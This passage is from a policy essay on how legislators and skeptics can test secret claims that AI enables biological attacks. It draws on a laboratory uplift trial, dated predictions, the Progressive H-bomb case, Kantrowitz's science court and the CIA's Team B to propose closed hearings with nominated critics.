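People disagree about what the laboratory trial implies for stronger models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans blame part of the result on mistakes that newer models no longer make. The models in the trial often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, so a repeat with newer models should show the biggest improvement on that task.

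There is also evidence that better models might not help novices much. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Participants may have needed to see someone do the work, and a better-written answer would not show them that. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and people may have become better at using these tools since.

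More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. That suggests AI wasn't needed for the task, and that a lack of hands-on training is less of an obstacle than many skeptics assume.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and having to do so would make a real attack harder. But they worked only during the sessions, while a real attacker could take longer or use specialised tools.

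A holder with a private threat model can always reply that the trial tested the wrong tasks, perhaps because the secret route avoids DNA assembly. The skeptic can't check this, so the objection is much more convincing if the holder raised it before the results came out. Ideally, the holder would help choose the harmless tasks and say publicly what result would count against the threat model.

### Predictions with a date

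Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the experts and forecasters had overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. Anyone can check the results against the predictions without knowing why those predictions were made.

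The same approach would work for a secret threat model. Suppose its holder predicts that by the end of 2027 a large trial will find novices with AI at least three times as likely to complete the core tasks as novices without it. Suppose also that a skeptic gives this result a 70% chance if the threat model is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. A correct prediction would then multiply the skeptic's odds that the threat model is right by 7, and a failed one would divide them by 3. A prediction that next year's AI models will score higher on biology tests would barely change those odds, because nearly everyone expects that anyway.

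Vague wording makes a prediction impossible to score. In 2023 Anthropic warned that the biological risk from AI could become real within two to three years. That period has ended. The company can call the warning correct because models have become much more capable, and a skeptic can call it wrong because nobody has used one to start a pandemic. The word "could" also fits either outcome. The warning would have been easier to judge if Anthropic had named a test and a score.

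Exceptions can also make a promise hard to check. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, checked Anthropic's promise to publish software flaws within 90 days of reporting them. In June he found ten that were past the deadline and still unpublished. But the policy also allowed a 14-day extension, a 45-day wait after a fix, and changes to the deadline in unusual circumstances, so he could not be sure that any of the ten broke the policy. The deadline may soon be shorter, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027.

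Successful precautions, such as filters on AI models and checks on DNA orders, can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score even without precautions. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a pandemic each year, there is a 99% chance of no AI-caused pandemic in ten years, so a decade without one would barely count against the claim.

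A better prediction is about something that happens earlier and that the precautions don't affect. Hong and colleagues, for example, gave their participants models without the usual filters, so the companies' filters could not have hidden a real effect. The holder can also predict what the precautions should detect. If filters and order checks are stopping would-be attackers, the companies that run them should see some attempts. The five cases of worrying research that Anthropic made public in September 2026 are evidence of this sort, although they involved trained scientists and so don't show that novices are trying.

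Some predictions would reveal too much if published, for example by naming the step that AI is about to make easy. The holder of the evidence could instead publish a hash of each one and reveal the text after the predicted date, when the information may be less dangerous. It would have to announce at the start how many predictions it had hashed and promise to reveal them all. Otherwise, it could reveal only the ones that came true.

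## Which procedures suit a hazardous threat model

When a court hides evidence, it is usually protecting whoever supplied it. Barak-Erez and Waxman give the examples of an informer high up in a terrorist organisation and a foreign intelligence service whose government needs to keep its help secret. In both cases, the court can often tell the suspect what he allegedly did without revealing the source. With a hazardous threat model, the disputed mechanism may itself be the secret. If a researcher claims that AI has made one step of an attack easy, a skeptic needs to know which step it is and why it used to be hard, but the same information could help an attacker. A gist detailed enough for the skeptic to dispute could therefore be nearly as dangerous as the full evidence.

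The American judge Robert Warren faced this problem in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Warren read secret statements from both sides' experts and blocked publication. He let neither side cross-examine the other's experts, and he turned down a suggestion that a panel of experts study the question.

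To show that Morland's article was dangerous, the government had to explain what he had got right. According to the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, the government's lawyers told the court that some of their own secret filings were more sensitive than the article. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that officials' public statements had also confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article that November. People who argue about a threat model can create a new hazard in the same way, because the strongest evidence that an idea is dangerous is often a more developed version of it.

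A research institute that cites a secret threat model can decline to discuss it, because nobody has a court's power to demand to see it. New laws could change this for companies. Ezell and Bucknall describe policy options that include moving risk assessments outside the company and limiting what it may keep confidential.

There is no agreed burden of proof either. Criminal courts set a high burden because they would rather free the guilty than convict the innocent. For a threat model, the right burden depends on what people would do in response. If an attack would cost $20 billion, a $2 billion precaution that reliably prevents it is worth taking when the chance of the attack is above 10%. If the precaution costs $8 billion, the chance must be above 40%. Two legislators could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it is strong enough, because they have different precautions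 in mind.

A trial also ends with a verdict, whereas a threat model that is wrong this year may be right next year because a better AI model has been released. Someone may therefore have to test it again, and few people can. Far fewer people could find the flaw in a virologist's account of an attack than there are barristers who can cross-examine a police officer, and some of those people will be the virologist's colleagues.

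### Taking the threat model apart

A threat model normally includes claims about who would attack, what AI would enable them to do, which steps they would follow, which defences might stop them and how much harm would result. Disclosing these claims carries different risks, so the holder can handle each one separately, and a skeptic doesn't have to treat the whole model as a single secret.

Claims about the attackers can mostly be public. Historians and criminologists can argue openly about how many people have tried to cause mass deaths, what training they had and why they failed. If the holder knows about a particular group from an informer, the source needs to stay secret, and a gist of the kind British courts use should work fairly well.

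The holder of the evidence can usually publish a summary of what AI adds, including the size of the effect, the number of people in the experiment and what the comparison group was allowed to use. Cleared readers would see the test questions and the AI's answers. Outsiders can also test the general claim with harmless materials, as Hong and colleagues did.

The steps of the attack need secrecy most. The public might learn how many there are, how many AI makes easier, and whether the main obstacle is knowledge, skill or materials. For some threat models even this would reveal too much, because an expert could guess the rest.

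Claims about defences are awkward to publish because attackers who read that a defence doesn't work learn where to go. The public can know which defences exist and who runs them. Cleared readers and the people who can close the gaps, such as DNA suppliers, should also see where the gaps are. Once a gap is closed, the holder of the evidence can often publish it, as software companies do with flaws they have fixed.

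Estimates of scale are usually safe, since an epidemiologist can work them out without knowing how anybody would make the virus.

Dividing the claims this way lets skeptics greatly weaken the case for a bad threat model without seeing the secret part. Suppose a holder believes that two people a year attempt a certain attack, that AI raises each one's chance of completing the steps from 1% to 5%, and that defences miss 30% of those who complete them. AI then adds 2 × 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.024 successful attacks a year, or about one every 42 years. If a skeptic shows from public records that only one person every five years attempts the attack, the estimated added risk falls by a factor of ten.

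Skeptics can also work out how large the withheld number must be to matter. If a legislature would act only on an added risk of at least 0.01 attacks a year, and everyone accepts the holder's other figures, then AI would have to raise the chance of completing the steps by at least 1.7 percentage points to justify action. A cleared reader would only need to say whether the file supports an increase that large. This would give the legislature the information it needs while revealing very little to an attacker.

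These procedures don't help much if most of the danger lies in one simple idea, as it did in the Tylenol poisonings. Someone who has such an idea may be able to publish only a probability.

### How the procedures compare

The table compares the procedures for a dispute about a hazardous threat model. The entries on leaks and faults are rough judgements based on the cases described earlier. The last row combines parts of several procedures and has no exact precedent.

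| Procedure | What the skeptic learns | Who chooses the reader | Leak risk | Chance of finding a fault | What the public can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading alone | The ruling and any open reasons | The state | Low | Low on technical points, higher on false claims of secrecy | An independent person looked, without expert help |
| Special advocate | Very little once the advocate has read the file | The excluded party, from a cleared list | Low | Moderate, but low on technical points | Somebody argued against the holder |
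| Gist | The summary | Nobody new reads the file | High if the mechanism is the secret | Moderate if the gist is precise, very low if it is vague | As much as the skeptic can, if the gist is public |
| Skeptic's own cleared expert | Advice, often without reasons | The skeptic, unless the holder objects | Moderate | High | A real opponent looked, but may be unable to explain the result |
| Evaluator invited by the company | A redacted report | The company | Low to moderate | Moderate, depending on time and access | What competent outsiders thought, on terms the company accepted |
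| Checks without access | Experimental results, scored predictions and opened files | There is no reader | Very low | High for public assumptions, very low for secret steps | Anyone can check the result |
| Hearing with a nominated critic | Answers to open objections, a gist and a vote | The skeptics, with a panel settling disputes | Moderate | High | How well the holder answered an opponent |

Checks that don't require access to the withheld evidence should normally come first, since they expose almost nothing. They may end the dispute, for example if a harmless experiment shows that the step in question was never an obstacle. A gist suits claims about attackers and scale. A judge is well suited to deciding whether the evidence holder needs the secrecy it wants, but not whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

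The secret steps should be checked by someone who understands them and wants to find a mistake. Special advocates have that motive but usually lack the scientific knowledge. Invited evaluators have the knowledge, but they depend on the company for access, which may make them less willing to find fault. In the 1970s, Americans designed two procedures that set experts against one another. One never had a full trial, and the other went badly in instructive ways.

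### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a new institution for cases where politicians need a scientific answer before scientists agree on one. Journalists later called it the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs 2010) explains that Kantrowitz distrusted the usual advisory committees because their members had often already made up their minds and were not accountable to the public. He wanted to separate questions of fact from questions of policy, and judges from advocates, and to publish the result. In 1975 he added cross-examination. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but were less likely to have taken sides.

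In *Science Court Experiment*, Kantrowitz (1977) wrote that the court would establish the facts so that non-scientists could decide what to do, but would not recommend any policy itself. A task force set up under President Gerald Ford suggested that the judges report which statements both sides accepted, their own findings on the disputed ones, and where the evidence did not allow a finding.

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Virginia in September 1976, and leaders of the main scientific societies backed a trial. Then Ford lost the election, and the new administration had other priorities. Minnesota's governor proposed a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on the procedure. By Kantrowitz's own account, the prospect of a science court did help once, by bringing experts together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women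 under 50, and professional societies changed their advice.

The best evidence comes from some small trials. The sociologist Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, refereed the early stages of one on whether the fields around power lines were harmful. Scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings for three years without discussing their differences directly. Mazur asked those who believed the fields were harmful for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who called the claims vague and impossible to test. The first group rewrote the list, and the opponents thought it much better. Mazur (1993) reports in *The Science Court* that the two sides in trials like this one always disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected.

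Mazur also found that nobody could settle the remaining disagreements, usually because the necessary data did not exist. He concluded that the judges were unnecessary and that a referee could publish what the two sides agreed and disagreed about. This is encouraging for disputes about threat models, because a referee costs much less than a court and much of the exchange can be public. If the two sides find they are arguing about an experiment nobody has run, somebody can run a harmless version of it. But when the threat model is hazardous, a neutral person still has to decide what the public may see.

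In every trial, the side that was losing the political argument wanted to take part, and the winning side had to be talked into it. An institute whose secret warning has already persuaded a legislature has little reason to show its evidence to an opponent. The legislature could change that by announcing that it will treat a refusal as a sign of weak evidence. This rule would be unfair if the only alternative to refusing were publication, which can do so much harm that even holders of strong evidence stay silent. A hearing with a handful of cleared readers should do them far less harm, so holders of strong evidence would usually gain by accepting, and outsiders could fairly take a refusal to suggest that the evidence is weak.

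Kantrowitz would probably have disliked a closed version of his court. *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness* summarises his 1989 essay, which argued that secrecy about technology harms a country more than it helps in the long run. He used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. A closed hearing gives the public only some of that information, so it makes sense only for the parts of a threat model that can't be made public.

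### Team B

In 1976 the CIA tried organised opposition by letting outsiders use secret evidence to challenge official estimates. Each year American intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. Members of a board that advised President Ford on intelligence thought these estimates understated the threat and wanted outsiders to examine the same data. The CIA's director, William Colby, put them off in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed.

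The board had some reason to complain. In 1966 the agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1976, and it had about 1,600. The official estimates came from a committee process, and Senator Malcolm Wallop later complained that dissenting views had long appeared only in small footnotes.

Three outside panels, known together as Team B, had full access to the data. Two studied technical questions, missile accuracy and air defences. The third and best known, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists two generals and the future deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz among those present. Members of the board that had asked for the exercise helped choose the panels.

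The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) judged it legitimate to invite outside experts to criticise the estimates. The committee found that the technical panels and the agencies' analysts had listened to one another, and that those panels had made a clear contribution. But it also found that the choice of members for Pipes's panel had "predetermined" the outcome, because they represented only part of the range of expert opinion. That panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when its job was to write an alternative to the current one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents.

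Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union might expect to achieve military superiority within ten years and use it to challenge the West directly. Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing disarmament. Garthoff compares the panel's claims with later evidence in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a CIA history. He finds that virtually all the panel's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that its corrections on important points always made the danger look greater. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also knew of no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them, and treated this lack of evidence as ominous.

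Not everyone accepts that the exercise failed. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in the Senate report that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it was reasonable to pick people who disagreed with them. Wallop objected that the committee had refused to judge which side was right, and that nobody can assess the quality of an argument without doing so. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report and argued that some of the analytical mistakes it described persist in American intelligence. Garthoff had worked on the arms control talks that Team B's supporters distrusted, but the number of bombers does not depend on anyone's politics, and the errors he lists are too consistent to be chance.

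Full access therefore didn't protect the critics from their own assumptions. It may even have given those assumptions more authority, because the people who held them had seen the secret data. Anyone organising a hearing on a threat model should expect a chosen critic to err in a predictable direction, and could appoint a second critic who errs the other way, such as someone who thinks the holder has understated the danger. Organisers should also keep to narrow questions. Team B worked best on missile accuracy and air defences and worst on what Soviet leaders wanted. This fits Mazur's experience that opponents can make progress once they have a list of specific claims.

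### A hearing from start to finish

A hypothetical case shows how these procedures could work together. A research institute tells a legislature that next year's AI models will remove the main obstacle to a certain kind of biological attack, but it won't name the obstacle publicly. A group of academics doubts the claim, and a legislative committee is considering expensive restrictions on AI companies.

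The committee appoints a biologist from a neighbouring field, a retired judge, and someone who has worked on keeping dangerous research secure, all from a list that both sides have accepted. Before the panel or anyone else reads the file, the institute publishes a hash of it so that no one can improve the evidence later without being noticed. The two sides agree on the exact claims in dispute, and the panel sets a date for publishing its findings.

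The skeptics then publish their objections. They ask whether the institute ran an experiment, whom it compared with whom, how it knows that this obstacle is the main one, and what other obstacles an attacker would still face. The institute answers publicly where it can. The skeptics drop some objections that were based on a misunderstanding of the claim, and the institute withdraws one statement that was too broad.

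For the rest, the skeptics nominate a critic, a laboratory scientist who agrees with them. The institute can object to a nominee for a specific reason, such as work for a rival, but the panel decides. The critic signs a secrecy agreement and spends three weeks with the file, including the laboratory notes and any failed experiments. The critic sends any request to question the skeptics to the panel, not the institute, and can hide a revealing question among a dozen ordinary ones.

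At a closed hearing, the critic cross-examines the researchers. According to the notes, three of the twelve volunteers who used AI had done similar laboratory work before. The researchers recalculate without those three, and the effect shrinks but doesn't disappear. The critic also presses them on two later steps of the attack, and they admit they haven't tested either.

The panel then decides, item by item, how much of the secret material the public can see. In its published gist, the panel reports that the institute ran an experiment with a comparison group, that AI helped novices past one obstacle, though by less than the institute first reported, and that the file contains no experiments on two further obstacles. The panel votes 3–0 that AI helps with the tested obstacle, and 2–1 against the claim that this obstacle is the main one. The critic adds a note on whether the gist is fair and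 which open objections the file answered.

The skeptics now know that the experiment was real and can concentrate on the two untested steps, though they have not learned what the obstacle is or how AI overcomes it. The committee knows that the claim it first heard was too strong.

### What an opponent adds

In other cases the critic will find nothing seriously wrong. The survival formula shows how much that should persuade people. As an illustration, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 33% chance that the institute's case is sound. A friendly reader might catch 20% of unsound cases (d = 0.2) and wrongly fault 5% of sound ones (f = 0.05). If the case survives this reader, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, and the outsider's estimate rises to 37%. An opponent might catch 60% of unsound cases and wrongly fault 10% of sound ones. If the case survives the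 opponent instead, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and the estimate rises to 53%.

If the friendly reader does report a fault, the outsider falls to 11%. If the opponent reports one, the outsider falls to 8%.

These differences can decide whether the review is worth holding. One of the earlier precautions is justified only above 10%, and the other only above 40%. If we assume for simplicity that the danger is real exactly when the institute's case is sound, a legislature at 33% would adopt the first and reject the second. The friendly reader's report can't change either decision, because it moves the probability only to 11% or 37%, which are both between the thresholds. The opponent's report can change either one. If a precaution's threshold were 20%, though, a fault reported by either reader would change the decision.

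The arithmetic also shows what was wrong with Team B. A very hostile critic might fault 90% of unsound cases and 80% of sound ones. When this critic reports a fault, the outsider's confidence that the case is sound should fall only from 33% to 31%, since the critic would probably have complained anyway. Now suppose a neutral panel examines each complaint and throws out three-quarters of the mistaken ones and a tenth of the valid ones. The combined test catches 81% of unsound cases and wrongly faults 20% of sound ones. If the panel upholds a fault, the outsider's confidence should fall to 11%, and if it upholds none, rise to 68%. A biased critic can therefore be very useful if somebody competent checks the complaints, but nobody did so publicly for Team B until the Cold War was over.

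### Objections to a closed hearing

The critic or the panel may be captured, coming to see things as the holder does. *Security Classification of Information* describes how easily officials claim inside knowledge they won't share, on the theory that anyone who knew what they knew would agree. A critic who has read the secret file could start to talk the same way. Requiring the critic to answer the skeptics' written objections one by one makes this harder, since outsiders learn much more from "the file contains no comparison group" than from "I was satisfied". The committee can pay the critic from a fund the holder doesn't control, and both sides can agree that the critic won't work for the holder for two years afterwards.

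The organisers of a review can also capture it. Team B's sponsors wanted a gloomier estimate and helped choose people who would write one. If the committee that appoints the panel already supports the restrictions, skeptics should insist on an equal say in choosing the panelists.

Leaks are a more serious objection, because the hearing gives the secret to at least four more people. At the 1% yearly risk per reader assumed earlier, the chance of a leak within a year is about 4%. That may be acceptable for a threat model that other researchers are likely to rediscover soon, but not for one whose release would probably lead to an attack. In the second case, the holder could reasonably refuse a hearing and offer only the claims about attackers and scale for public criticism. If a hearing does go ahead, the panel can reduce the risk by asking for no more detail than each question requires. A polished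 proof may be more dangerous than the original file, as it was in the *Progressive* case.

Someone may also leak the conclusions. Details of Team B's work reached newspapers several times, and the Senate committee found the published accounts garbled and one-sided. One article falsely reported that the team had completely reversed the official estimate. Readers couldn't check, because the team's report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), was classified Top Secret. Publishing a gist on a date fixed in advance gives people less reason to leak and gives readers something to compare with a leak.

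Critics of the science court feared that its findings would sound more final than the evidence justified. Jurs recounts that some compared it to the Church's trial of Galileo, while others warned that a fair procedure can give a result a "false validity" without making it accurate. This objection applies more strongly to a closed hearing than to Kantrowitz's open one, because outsiders can't see how good the arguments were. The holder may also advertise that its threat model has "passed independent review". The panel should therefore vote on specific claims, publish any dissent, and say how long the critic had, which data they saw and which questions nobody tested.

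The procedure is also expensive. If the critic works for six weeks, the three panel members for two weeks each, and the institute's staff and a security officer for a combined six weeks, the hearing takes 18 weeks of skilled work. At $5,000 a week, that costs $90,000, not counting a secure room. This is small compared with a $40 billion stockpile of respirators, but far too much to spend on every alarming claim whose evidence is withheld. The shortage of people able to act as critics is probably a tighter limit than money. Most disputes should stop after the written exchange, which needs only a referee.

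Finally, some of the best skeptics will refuse to read secret evidence. Morland and the editors of *The Progressive* declined security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell them what had happened in the closed hearings. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, from the magazine's archive, records that two of the experts, Richtmyer and Schwartz, refused clearance on principle.

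Skeptics who won't sign a secrecy agreement can still write the open objections and help choose the critic. The magazine's side had nobody who had worked on weapon design until Ray Kidder came forward. He designed nuclear weapons at a government laboratory, already had access to the secrets, and had argued for years that the central idea should be declassified because civilian researchers needed it. He could dispute the government's technical claims on equal terms. Skeptics could look for a similar critic, one who already knows the secret and disagrees with the holder about how dangerous it is.
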